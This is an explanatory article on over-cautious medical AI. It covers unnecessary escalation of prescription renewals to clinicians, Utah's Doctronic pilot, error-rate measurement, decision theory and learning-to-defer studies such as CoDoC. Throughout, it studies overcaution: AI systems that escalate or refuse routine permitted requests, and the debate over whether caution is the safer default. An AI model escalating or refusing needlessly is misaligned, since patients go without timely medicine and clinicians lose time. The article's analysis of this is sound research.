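# Over-cautious medical AI: unnecessary escalation to clinicians and how it is measured

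## What escalation is, and when it is too much

In medical AI, escalation means passing a case to a clinician instead of deciding or advising on it. Machine-learning researchers call this deferral. Developers build it into programs that renew prescriptions, answer patients' questions or sort referrals, so that a clinician takes over where the software might go wrong. An escalation is unnecessary if the case turns out not to have needed a clinician. An over-cautious system makes many unnecessary escalations, and each one takes up a clinician's time and usually keeps a patient waiting. But a system that escalates less may also pass on fewer of the cases that do need a clinician.

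### A renewal with nothing to decide

A hypothetical patient in Utah has taken clopidogrel, which hinders blood clotting, since a minor stroke two years ago. She has four tablets left and no refills. Under a state pilot, she can request a renewal through Doctronic, a company whose chatbot handles about 190 common medicines. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the chatbot confirms a patient's identity, asks about medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. According to a company founder in The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utahns can use A.I. to renew their drug prescriptions* (2026), it also asks which other drugs the patient takes, whether she is taking this one and whether it is working. She pays $4. Once physicians no longer have to approve renewals in advance, a request that raises no issue goes straight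 to her pharmacy.

A patient asks Doctronic to refill her clopidogrel, a drug that makes bleeding more likely. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposes that Doctronic ask every patient on the drug about signs of bleeding, including unusual bruising, before each refill. A yes to any question should send the request to a physician. The patient has a large bruise on her shin, so she answers yes to the question about bruising.

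The chatbot transfers her to a doctor who works for Doctronic's telehealth service. The doctor asks about the bruise, learns that she walked into a coffee table and that nothing else has changed, and renews the prescription at the same dose. How much the transfer harms her depends almost entirely on how soon the doctor is free. Doctronic's founders told the Tribune that they have Utah-licensed doctors on call at all times. If so, she may lose a quarter of an hour. If the first open appointment is next week, her tablets run out before then, and she spends several days without a drug meant to prevent a second stroke. She could also look for a doctor elsewhere, but a new patient in Utah may wait several weeks or months for an appointment, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which also cites an estimate that 22.1% of the state's adults have no primary care provider.

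The software followed its rule throughout, so the escalation was necessary by that rule, though unnecessary in the doctor's opinion. It can also be judged by the patient's later health, and if she has no bleed, the consultation averted nothing. Researchers call the basis for such a judgment the reference standard. It may be one clinician, a panel, a guideline or the patient's outcome, and a count of unnecessary escalations means little unless the reader knows which one was used.

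### Refusals, alerts and triage advice

An escalation hands the case to someone. Utah's agreement with Doctronic requires one whenever a case falls outside established guidelines, is clinically complex or involves conflicting information, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the state's medical licensing board. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. A careful count keeps those requests separate because the software did not initiate them.

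A refusal, unlike an escalation, does not pass the case to a clinician. Doctronic's system, for example, may not renew controlled substances, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports "hard stops" against dispensing them. A patient who meets such a stop has to find a prescriber on her own. Refusing too much is also over-cautious, but it takes no time from the service's clinicians and is not counted as escalation, so a developer could lower the escalation rate by making the software refuse more often. Some writers confuse refusals with escalations. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the pilot's escalated cases as denials, but the state's own summary, which Human Progress reproduces, records that these patients got a telehealth appointment.

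An alert goes to a clinician who already has the case. For example, hospital prescribing software may warn a doctor about two interacting drugs as she types the order. The decision stays with the doctor, and a needless alert takes a few seconds of her time and makes her less willing to read the next one. A needless escalation creates a consultation that would not otherwise have happened. Alerts and escalations can also go to different people. Doctronic escalates to its own telehealth doctors. It does not alert the physician who first prescribed a drug when it renews the prescription, as co-founder Matt Pavelle acknowledged in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026).

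Triage advice tells a patient whether to seek care, where, and how soon. Online symptom checkers, which are websites and apps, give this kind of advice. *Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Online Symptom Checkers* (Riboli-Sasco, El-Osta and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 14 studies of them. Unlike escalation, triage advice does not hand the case to a clinician. The patient decides whether to act on it, and the emergency department may not know about her until she arrives. Triage errors also vary in size, because urgency has several levels, whereas escalation is a yes-or-no decision. Over-triage means assigning more urgency than the reference standard gives, and under-triage means assigning less. A chatbot that sends someone to the emergency department with a complaint that a family doctor could see next week has over-triaged her, even though she did need a clinician. An over-triage figure therefore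 cannot be used as a figure for unnecessary escalation, though both describe caution and both kinds of error can crowd a service.

### Four rates from one table

Under the chosen reference standard, each case either needed a clinician or did not, and the system either escalated it or handled it itself, which gives four cells. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 renewal requests, 50 of which needed a clinician.

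| | Needed a clinician | Did not need one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Escalated** | 45 (needed escalations) | 95 (unnecessary escalations) | 140 |
| **Handled by the AI** | 5 (missed escalations) | 855 (rightly handled) | 860 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow, and they differ mainly in what goes under the line:

- The escalation rate is escalated cases divided by all cases: 140 / 1,000, or 14%. The remaining 86% is the system's coverage, the share of cases it handles itself.
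- The unnecessary share is unnecessary escalations divided by all escalations: 95 / 140, or 68%.
- The false escalation rate is unnecessary escalations divided by all cases that did not need a clinician: 95 / 950, or 10%.
- The missed-escalation rate is missed escalations divided by all cases that did need one: 5 / 50, or 10%.

In diagnostic testing terms, the last three are one minus the positive predictive value, one minus the specificity and one minus the sensitivity.

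The same system therefore looks restrained or wasteful depending on the line one reads. It leaves 90% of the straightforward requests alone, which sounds good. The physician at the other end finds that about two of every three cases on her list gave her nothing to do. Both descriptions are accurate. The gap comes from the base rate, the proportion of cases that need a clinician at all: 10% of a very large group outnumbers 90% of a very small one. If *p* is the base rate, *f* the false escalation rate and *m* the missed-escalation rate, then

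unnecessary share = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *m*)*p*].

With *p* at 5% and both error rates at 10%, this gives the 68% above. If 400 of the 1,000 requests had needed a clinician, software with the same error rates would have made 360 needed escalations and 60 unnecessary ones. The unnecessary share would have dropped to 14% only because the patients were sicker. To bring the share under 20% in the original set while still catching the same 45 cases, the system could make at most 11 unnecessary escalations among the 950 requests that did not need a clinician, a false escalation rate of about 1.2%.

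A service can measure its unnecessary share with little extra work, because a clinician already sees each escalated case and can note whether it needed her. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports a figure of this kind from Utah, where physicians judged 31% of escalations overly cautious. To measure the false escalation rate or the missed-escalation rate, someone must also judge the cases that the AI kept, which means 860 more files in the invented set.

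Even a full review can overlook missed escalations. A patient taking the diabetes drug metformin may answer every question truthfully and trigger no rule, even though her kidney function has declined since her last blood test. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes a *JAMA Internal Medicine* commentary on the Utah pilot: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A reviewer who reads only what the chatbot gathered will also miss the decline and mark the case as correctly handled, so the measured missed-escalation rate will be too low.

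A badly chosen reference standard can also hide over-caution. One study in the symptom-checker review used 168 records from an emergency department and classified every patient as an emergency because they had all come there. By that standard, advice to go to the emergency department can never count as over-triage. Riboli-Sasco and colleagues objected that coming to an emergency department does not show that a patient needs emergency treatment.

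### Review before and after the decision takes effect

Clinicians may also supervise the AI by checking cases it did not escalate, and the timing of that check changes the burden of an unnecessary escalation. Review is prospective if a clinician checks the AI's decision before it takes effect, and retrospective if the check comes afterwards. The Utah agreement moves from prospective to retrospective review. According to the pharmacy-benefit company Healthesystems, physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals before the renewals reach a pharmacy, the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then a monthly sample of 5–10%.

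Under prospective review, all 1,000 patients in the invented set wait for a clinician, whatever the AI does. She reads and signs a prepared file for 860 of them, but has to speak to the other 140 or ask for more information. The 95 unnecessary escalations therefore create a modest amount of extra work for her. She also reviews the five missed cases before the pharmacy dispenses any drug, so she has a chance to catch them.

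Retrospective review makes both kinds of error more serious. 860 patients get their medicine at once, and only patients whose cases the system escalated have to wait. The system causes the entire delay for the 95 who did not need a clinician. The five patients whose cases it missed may have been taking their tablets for days before anyone looks at the file. With the same software and the same patients, an unnecessary share of 68% may be tolerable in the first arrangement and hard to defend in the second.

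Sampling also makes missed escalations hard to measure. A random 5–10% of the 860 cases that the AI handled is 43 to 86 files, and more often than not such a sample includes none of the five missed escalations. Clinicians still see every unnecessary escalation. A service that reviews only a sample will therefore have much more evidence of over-caution than of misses, and anyone who adjusts the system based on that evidence will tend to make it escalate less.

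### Safety failure or sensible default

People disagree about whether over-caution is itself a safety problem. Those who think it is argue that patients who wait may go without treatment, and that needless referrals take clinicians away from people who need them. The Utah office cites an estimate that links some 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed, and Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that friction in getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. Pavelle has a product to sell, and neither number isolates patients delayed by an unnecessary escalation. The Utah office also calls over-caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, as TechTarget reports, presumably because a wasted consultation is the less serious mistake while nobody knows the missed-escalation rate. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group,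 argues that renewals often require individual judgment about whether a patient's condition has changed, so it would dispute some of the escalations counted as unnecessary. The Utah office does accept that less over-caution would improve access in the long term if safety does not suffer, so much of the disagreement is about how much evidence on missed cases is needed first.

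## Theory: when passing a case on does more good than harm

Whether an AI should pass a case to a clinician depends on how likely it is to get the case wrong and on how bad an uncaught mistake would be compared with the burden of a consultation. Under decision theory, the system should escalate when its risk of error is above a certain threshold and otherwise decide the case itself. This rule is easy to derive but hard to apply, because the AI's estimate of its own risk may be wrong, a consultation is a greater burden when the clinician is busy, and people disagree about how to weigh harm.

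### The break-even risk

Let *p* be the chance that the AI errs if it decides a case alone, *m* the cost of an error that nobody catches, and *e* the cost of an escalation, including the clinician's time and the patient's wait. Any unit will do, so long as both costs use the same one. If the AI handles the case, the expected cost is *pm*. If it escalates and the clinician always decides correctly, the cost is *e*. Escalating is therefore cheaper when *pm* is greater than *e*, or

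*p* > *e*/*m*.

If a consultation does 2 units of harm and an uncaught error does 100, the threshold is a 2% risk of error. A request with a 3% risk should go to a clinician, and one with a 0.5% risk should not.

The rule comes from early work on machines that read characters. Chow (1957) gave weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine declines to name a character. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then described the best rejection rule and the general relation between errors and rejections. In the usual statement of Chow's rule, an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of *c*, and the machine rejects when its best answer has a probability of 1 − *c* or less. Its chance of error is then at least *c*, so *c* corresponds to *e*/*m*. The machine does not need a precise probability for every case. *Classification with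 Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with *c* = 0.2, where the machine needs to know only whether an answer is more than 80% likely to be right, not whether the figure is 88% or 96%.

Some values of *e* make escalation pointless. According to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a rejection must carry a larger penalty than a correct answer and a smaller one than an error. For a yes-or-no question, the penalty must be less than half that of an error, because a random guess is right half the time. A consultation usually carries a far smaller penalty than a serious drug error, so medical thresholds will tend to be low.

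*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of rejection, or passing a case on, vary from case to case. In prescription renewal, the cost of an error varies too. Suppose a wrong renewal costs 1,000 for clopidogrel and 20 for a hay-fever tablet, and a consultation costs 2. Escalation is then worthwhile when the risk of error exceeds 0.2% for clopidogrel or 10% for the hay-fever tablet. A single 2% threshold would escalate too few clopidogrel requests and too many hay-fever requests.

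### Clinicians make mistakes too

The derivation so far assumes a perfect clinician. If she errs at rate *r*, and her errors cost as much as the AI's, an escalation costs *e* + *rm*. The condition becomes

*p* > *e*/*m* + *r*.

When *e*/*m* and *r* are both 2%, the break-even risk doubles to 4%. If the AI errs less often than the clinician, escalation adds errors even if the consultation is free.

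Using a single *r* for all cases is a simplification. A case that is hard for the AI, perhaps because the patient's answers conflict, may also be hard for the doctor. The benefit of consulting the doctor depends on the gap between their error rates on that particular case. If the AI would err 30% of the time and the doctor 29%, the consultation makes almost no difference. The doctor's error rate may also rise if most of the cases on her list need no action and she starts to skim them. Some theoretical work leaves *r* out. For instance, Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, assume that human reviewers always judge social-media posts correctly.

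### A thousand requests

Take a new invented set of 1,000 renewal requests, which an AI has sorted by risk. Assume again that clinicians are perfect.

| Risk group | Requests | Chance that the AI errs | Expected errors | Escalations per error averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 30% | 30 | 3.3 |
| Middle | 200 | 3% | 6 | 33 |
| Low | 700 | 0.5% | 3.5 | 200 |

If the AI decides every case, the expected number of errors is 39.5. Escalating the high-risk group reduces this to 9.5. Also escalating the middle group reduces it to 3.5, with about 33 escalations for each further error averted. Escalating the low-risk group as well reduces it to zero, but takes 200 escalations for each further error averted.

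Which policy is cheapest depends on *e*. With *m* = 100, the total costs are:

| Policy | Expected errors left | Total cost if *e* = 2 | Total cost if *e* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate none | 39.5 | 3,950 | 3,950 |
| Escalate the top 100 | 9.5 | 1,150 | **1,450** |
| Escalate the top 300 | 3.5 | **950** | 1,850 |
| Escalate all 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 5,000 |

At *e* = 2 the threshold is 2%, so the middle group goes to the clinician. Raising *e* to 5 raises the threshold to 5%, so the AI keeps that group.

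The best policy at *e* = 2 still produces many unnecessary escalations. If a case needed a clinician only when the AI would have got it wrong, 36 of the 300 escalations were needed and 264 (88%) were not. A high share of unnecessary escalations therefore does not prove over-caution, because a low threshold guarantees a high share. At a 2% threshold, the AI would have been right on 98 of every 100 borderline cases it passes on. Physicians in Utah judged 31% of the chatbot's escalations overly cautious, but that figure alone does not show whether it escalates too often or too seldom.

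Averages can also mislead in the other direction, by hiding escalations that rarely avert an error. The service's 300 escalations avert one error for about every eight consultations, which seems worthwhile even at *e* = 5, but that figure combines 100 very productive escalations with 200 that avert an error only once in 33. To find out whether a system escalates too much, a reviewer has to look at the least risky cases it passes on.

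If clinicians err 2% of the time, escalating the top 300 leaves 9.5 expected errors, 6 of them the clinicians' own. Escalating everything leaves 20, because clinicians would then also decide 700 simple requests on which the AI errs only 0.5% of the time. At *e* = 2, the policy with the lowest total is now to escalate the top 100, which gives 1,350, compared with 1,550 for the top 300.

### The risk-coverage curve

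A risk-coverage curve shows the same trade-off for every possible threshold. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, a study of how well medical image models know when they are wrong, build one by ranking decisions from most to least confident. The horizontal axis is coverage, and the vertical axis is the error rate among the cases that the AI handles itself. The 1,000 requests give this curve:

```
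Error rate among the cases that the AI handles

4.0% |                                        *
3.5% |
3.0% |
2.5% |                                      *
2.0% |
1.5% |
1.0% |                                    *
0.5% |*****************************
0.0% +-----------------------------------------
      0%                         70%     90% 100%
                     Coverage
```

Up to 70% coverage, the AI handles only low-risk requests and its error rate stays at 0.5%. At 90% coverage, it also handles the medium-risk requests, and the rate is about 1.1%. Most of the increase comes in the last 10%, as the AI takes on high-risk requests. The rate is 2.6% at 95% coverage and just under 4% with no escalation.

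To decide where to stop escalating, it helps to plot the errors left against the number of escalations. The errors fall by 0.30 per escalation over the first 100 requests, by 0.03 over the next 200, and by 0.005 after that. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) uses Chow's work to show that, in general, the steepness of this line equals the rejection threshold at the best operating point. A service should therefore keep escalating until one more consultation prevents only *e*/*m* errors.

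The benefit of caution depends on how well the AI sorts risky requests from safe ones. Suppose it made the same 39.5 errors but could not tell them apart, so that every request carried a 3.95% risk. Escalating 300 requests at random would then leave about 28 errors, compared with 3.5 for the sorted system. The unsorted system would need 760 escalations to get down to 9.5 errors, which the sorted system reaches with 100. A system can therefore cut unnecessary escalations by raising its threshold, which moves it along the same curve and lets more errors through, or by sorting better, which gives it a better curve and avoids the extra errors.

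### When the AI misjudges its own risk

Chow's rule gives the best trade-off only if the system's probabilities are known exactly, which is impossible in practice, according to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018). When the threshold is low, even small mistakes in the probabilities can add a lot to the total cost. Suppose the AI in the example misjudges a risk by two percentage points. If it puts the risk of its low-risk requests at 2.5% when it is really 0.5%, it will escalate all 1,000 requests at a 2% threshold, and the total cost will rise from 950 to 2,000. If it instead puts the middle group's risk at 1% when it is really 3%, it will keep 200 requests that it should have passed on, and six more errors will go uncaught.

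Tang and Chen found far larger gaps. They trained one medical image model in two ways, once to write its answer as text and once to give a probability for each possible answer. The text version's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points when it classified images and 30 points when it looked for findings on chest X-rays. The gaps for the probability version were 8 points and 1 point, with similar accuracy. They had to reconstruct the text version's probabilities from its output, which may account for part of the difference. The text version's confidence was mostly too high, and a system with that fault will escalate too little. An underconfident system will escalate cases that it could have handled.

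When the probabilities contain errors, a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off, so *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each type of answer. For example, a renewal service could require more certainty to renew a prescription than to decline. Another method sets the thresholds using the system's measured performance and the weight given to each type of error, sometimes with a cap on the share of cases rejected.

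A service can also escalate a fixed number of cases, which requires the AI to rank them correctly but not to give accurate probabilities. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) describes a system that reads medical reports, ranks them by how far its probability lies from 50%, and passes the least certain ones to a person. The drawback of a fixed quota is that it doesn't change with the number of risky cases. On a day with 20 risky requests, a quota of 100 also escalates 80 others, and on a day with 200 it leaves 100 risky ones with the AI.

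### A longer queue raises the cost of escalating

The rule's other simplification is that it treats *e* as fixed. Each escalated case joins a queue and delays both its own patient and the cases behind it.

Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, a study by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, start from the simplest version. Cases arrive at random for one clinician, who takes them in order of arrival and spends a varying amount of time on each. If *λ* cases arrive per hour and she can clear *μ* per hour, the average number of cases waiting or in progress is *λ*/(*μ* − *λ*). Dividing by the arrival rate gives the average time from a case's arrival to its completion, 1/(*μ* − *λ*) hours. For a clinician who can clear 10 cases an hour:

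| Arrivals per hour | Average time to completion | Total delay that one more case adds, over all patients |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 9 | 60 minutes | 10 hours |
| 9.5 | 120 minutes | 40 hours |

Suppose that six cases an hour need the clinician and the AI sends her three more that do not. She spends an average of six minutes on each case, so the unnecessary ones take up 18 minutes of her hour. They also make the six patients who do need her wait an average of an hour for a decision, instead of 15 minutes. A service that counts only the clinician's time when it measures the harm from unnecessary escalations will miss most of it, because the delay falls on other patients.

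The last column of the table, which comes from the slope of *λ*/(*μ* − *λ*), shows why *e* rises with load. At six arrivals an hour, an extra case adds 38 minutes of waiting, 15 of them for its own patient. At nine arrivals an hour, it adds 10 hours, 16 times as much, and nine of those hours fall on other people. If delay were the only harm from escalating, a system that was right to escalate at a 1% risk with six arrivals an hour should require a 16% risk with nine.

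The exact waiting times depend on the assumptions. The formula applies to a queue that has run at the same load for a long time, so a clinic that closes at five may never reach the two-hour average. Appointments would also shorten waits by making arrivals more regular. But waits rise steeply near full capacity in any queue with irregular arrivals.

Lykouris and Weng object on these grounds to the usual theory of algorithms that learn when to defer, which assigns a fixed penalty to each deferral. In their alternative, the system estimates the loss that a human review would prevent and the delay it would cause, judging the delay from the number of similar cases already waiting. It sends the case for review only if the prevented loss is larger than the delay. In their simulations, this rule clearly outperformed rules that ignored congestion. They studied content moderation, where Facebook had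 about 15,000 reviewers for some 60 billion posts a month. A medical service might hesitate to copy their rule, because two patients with the same risk could get different treatment if one asked at a busy time, and more errors would go uncaught whenever the service was short of staff. The service could add clinicians instead. In the example, raising capacity from 10 cases an hour to 13 would bring the average time back to 15 minutes.

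### Sorting the queue by urgency

One reply is that unnecessary escalations cannot hold up urgent cases if the clinician sees those first instead of taking cases in order of arrival.

The queue model supports this when the sorting is accurate. Suppose the clinician interrupts less urgent work whenever an urgent case arrives, and the software puts all six needed cases ahead of the three unnecessary ones. The six then take 15 minutes each, the same as if the unnecessary cases did not exist, and the three take two and a half hours each. Total waiting time is the same as before, but more of it falls on the people least harmed by waiting.

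Thompson and colleagues applied the model to software that moves suspicious scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. They assumed a radiologist who is busy 80% of the time, software that flags 95% of diseased scans and about 11% of healthy ones, and a disease that affects one patient in ten. The software then saves the average diseased patient roughly 36 minutes of waiting. (One passage in the paper gives about an hour, which is longer than the 40-minute average wait without the software.) In a quiet clinic it saves a few minutes at most.

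*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) later tested the model against 11,252 chest scans from before and after one academic hospital introduced software that flags suspected blood clots in the lung. During working hours, the average time to a first report on scans that showed a clot fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes, compared with a predicted saving of about 30 minutes. At nights and weekends, when fewer scans arrived, it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, close to the predicted saving of about 2 minutes, but a drop that small could easily be chance. This is decent evidence that sorting helps most when the queue is long, though it comes from one hospital, and the researchers had to drop about a third of the scans because the recorded times were impossible. They also timed only scans that showed a clot, so we can't tell how much longer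 other patients waited.

Sorting protects urgent patients only if the software recognises them. If it ranks one of the six needed cases with the three unnecessary ones, that patient waits two hours instead of the one hour she would have waited in an unsorted queue. An over-cautious system may also rate the unnecessary cases as urgent, for the same reason that it escalated them. If all nine cases carry an urgent flag, everyone waits an hour, as before. Thompson and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the software's sensitivity in their simulation. As it flagged more scans, the time saved for patients with clots rose, levelled off and then fell, reaching zero when the software flagged everything.

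### Who sets the costs, and who bears them

No measurement can settle what *m* and *e* should be. A study might show that a policy causes six more drug errors per 1,000 requests and saves 200 consultations, but whether that is a good exchange depends on how one weighs a patient's injury against other patients' waiting and a clinician's time. Strong and colleagues write that the threshold in their system depends on "operational constraints and/or risk appetite", but they do not specify whose risk appetite should count.

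A service makes this judgment even if nobody writes it down. In the example with perfect clinicians, escalating only the top 100 requests makes sense if catching an error is worth between about 3 and 33 consultations. Escalating the top 300 implies a value between 33 and 200, and escalating everything implies more than 200. A regulator could work out how a company weighs errors against consultations by looking at the riskiest cases its AI handles without escalating.

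The harms from uncaught errors and unnecessary escalations fall on different people. The patient bears most of the harm from an uncaught error, and the developer shares it only if she sues, a regulator steps in or the news drives customers away. An unnecessary escalation uses the service's clinician time, makes the escalated patient wait and lengthens the wait for patients behind her in the queue. A company that charges a flat fee and pays its own doctors will notice the lost clinician time at once but has little reason to count the longer queue, so it could set *e* too low as easily as too high. A licensing board is likely to hear about a patient harmed by a wrong renewal and much less likely to hear about one who waited a week for no reason, which gives it a motive to favour a high *m*.

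*e* also varies between patients. A delay that leaves one patient without clopidogrel may hardly matter to another who has a month's supply left or can see her family doctor the next day.

The developer of a new service also has to set its threshold before knowing *p*, and the theory gives some support for starting cautiously. Lykouris and Weng point out that a human review is worth more than the error it may prevent, because the reviewer's answer also improves the system's later decisions. If the system never sends a type of case for review, it never learns whether it handles that type well. Their algorithm therefore sends some cases to reviewers purely to learn from them, but allows only one such case in the queue at a time so that learning does not use up the reviewers' capacity. This argument justifies extra escalations only while the system still has something to learn from the answers,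 and only if the developer uses them. Retrospective review could provide the same answers without making anyone wait, but only after any errors had reached patients.

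## Retrospective tests of systems that learn when to defer

To apply the threshold rule, a system has to estimate how likely it is to misjudge a case, and ideally how likely the clinician is to misjudge it. Researchers check these estimates on old scans or records for which they know both the outcome and what a clinician decided at the time. They let the system choose which cases to escalate, then score the clinician's original decision on those cases and the AI's answer on the rest. In one large test on British mammograms, such a system found as many cancers as two human readers, with a third of the reading and fewer false alarms. Other tests found no gain, in two of them because the AI was already clearly better than the clinicians.

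### Rules, cut-offs and a second model

The simplest systems escalate by fixed rules. A developer lists drugs or red-flag symptoms, such as chest pain, and the software sends every matching case to a clinician. The bleeding questions proposed for clopidogrel in Utah work this way. Clinicians can read the list and dispute individual entries, and the software needs no estimate of its own accuracy. But a rule treats everyone who matches it alike. If 40 of 1,000 patients report a bruise and two of them have a bleeding problem, a rule that escalates every reported bruise makes 38 unnecessary escalations.

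Sometimes asking the patient another question would remove the need to defer. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), a paper on language models that work with incomplete patient information, separates asking the patient for more details from passing the case to a clinician. A chatbot that asked the hypothetical Utah patient how she got her bruise might not have needed to pass her case to a doctor.

A confidence cut-off, as in Chow's rule, escalates a case when the model's probability for its best answer falls below a threshold, such as 90%. It doesn't account for the clinician's ability, and the clinician may find the same case just as hard. Some developers therefore train a second model, called a rejector, to predict whether the AI or the clinician will do better on each case.

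### Learning to defer, step by step

Computer scientists call this last approach learning to defer. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel described it in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag gave it a firmer mathematical basis in 2020.

Training starts with old cases for which the developer has the correct answer, the AI's answer and the clinician's answer. The next step is to put a cost on each choice. Let *d* be 1 if the system escalates a case and 0 if it keeps it, and let *c* be the cost of a consultation when an error costs 1. Then

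cost = (1 − *d*) × [AI wrong] + *d* × ([clinician wrong] + *c*),

where a bracket equals 1 if the words inside it are true and 0 if they are not. With *c* = 0.05, there are four possibilities:

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | Keep (0 against 0.05) | Keep (0 against 1.05) |
| **AI wrong** | Escalate (1 against 0.05) | Keep (1 against 1.05) |

The AI and the clinician can each be right or wrong, and of the four possible combinations, escalation helps only when the AI would be wrong and the clinician right. When both would be wrong, the system should keep the case, because a consultation would take a clinician's time without improving the answer. A system that uses a confidence cut-off would probably escalate such a case, because the AI's confidence is likely to be low.

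Nobody knows in advance whether the AI or the clinician will be right about a new patient, so the rejector learns to predict which choice will have the lower penalty, using information such as the image and the AI's output. A yes-or-no choice is awkward to train on because its penalty changes in jumps, and training algorithms need a quantity they can reduce gradually. Mozannar and Sontag treated "defer" as one more answer alongside the diagnoses and found a smooth substitute for the penalty that leads to the same best policy if there is enough data.

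Some versions train the diagnostic AI and the rejector together. Two-stage versions train only the rejector, which suits a hospital that has bought a commercial AI and can't alter it.

The developer still decides how cautious the system will be. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020), a study of antibiotic choice, gives the system the reward for the doctor's recorded prescription when it defers, plus a bonus that the researchers varied from 0 to 0.10. A larger bonus encourages more escalation, even with the same patients and doctors.

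### CoDoC on mammograms and chest X-rays

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) tested CoDoC, a two-stage system they developed at Google and DeepMind. They published the work in *Nature Medicine* the following year. CoDoC's rejector, which decides when to escalate, uses only the diagnostic AI's confidence score. It estimates from past cases how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score, smooths out random variation in those estimates, and escalates cases in the range of scores where the clinicians do better. The smoothing helped most when there were few past cases to learn from.

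The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Of these women, 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

| Who decides | Cancers found | Women without cancer not recalled | Human reads per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
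| CoDoC, escalating to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC, escalating to two readers | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

The version that escalated to two readers would have recalled 41 women per 1,000 for further tests instead of 48. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives, though the percentages in the table imply about 20%. They also claim that CoDoC with one reader was more accurate than double reading while requiring 15% of a single reader's work. But at that setting it found about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers. Another one-reader setting found 72.6% of cancers but recalled about twice as many healthy women as double reading did.

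At 0.7 reads per woman, the two-reader version must still have escalated between a quarter and a third of the mammograms. Only 16 in every 1,000 women had cancer, so if the women without cancer did not need a reader, more than nine in ten escalations were unnecessary. The share is even higher in the ordinary service, which sends every mammogram to two readers.

A second test used a different AI and 7,074 examinations from New York. CoDoC found the same proportion of cancers as the radiologists, cleared 90.9% of women without cancer compared with the radiologists' 84.5%, and needed 53% fewer reads. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one more miss would have lowered the detection rate by three percentage points.

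For tuberculosis, the researchers tested CoDoC with five commercial AI products that used chest X-rays to identify who should have a laboratory test. The X-rays came from 23,954 people in Dhaka, half used for training and half for testing. With CoDoC, three of the products correctly ruled out a larger share of people without tuberculosis, an increase of 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, while between about a quarter and a third of cases were escalated. CoDoC did not improve the two strongest products. To find out whether a better rejector would have helped, the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves, and it still made almost no difference. For those two products, any escalation based on confidence would have used radiologists' time without improving the result.

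### Other tests on medical images

Several teams have tried to reduce escalations without losing accuracy. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) gave the component that decides when to defer information about how uncertain the diagnosis was. For detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, this cut the escalation rate from 69% to 36% at the same F1 score of 0.96. The F1 score combines the share of diseased patients found with the share of positive calls that are correct, so the balance between the two may have changed even though the score did not. The result still suggests that many of the original escalations were avoidable.

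*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that the need for a radiologist fell by 73.7% to 92.0% for scans of liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the AI at recognising early scarring, a difference a rejector can use to decide which scans to send to a radiologist. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025) reports that, on older Dutch mammograms, a strategy combining AI and radiologists cut radiologists' workload by 38% with similar recall and detection rates.

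To show that escalation helped, a combined system has to outperform the AI alone as well as the clinicians alone. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* tested an AI that looked for signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition, and escalated to physicians when unsure. The combination was right 86.9% of the time, compared with 84.7% for the AI alone and 80.8% for physicians alone. The uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the combination's advantage over the AI alone could be due to chance. Under this arrangement, the AI could decide up to 79% of cases.

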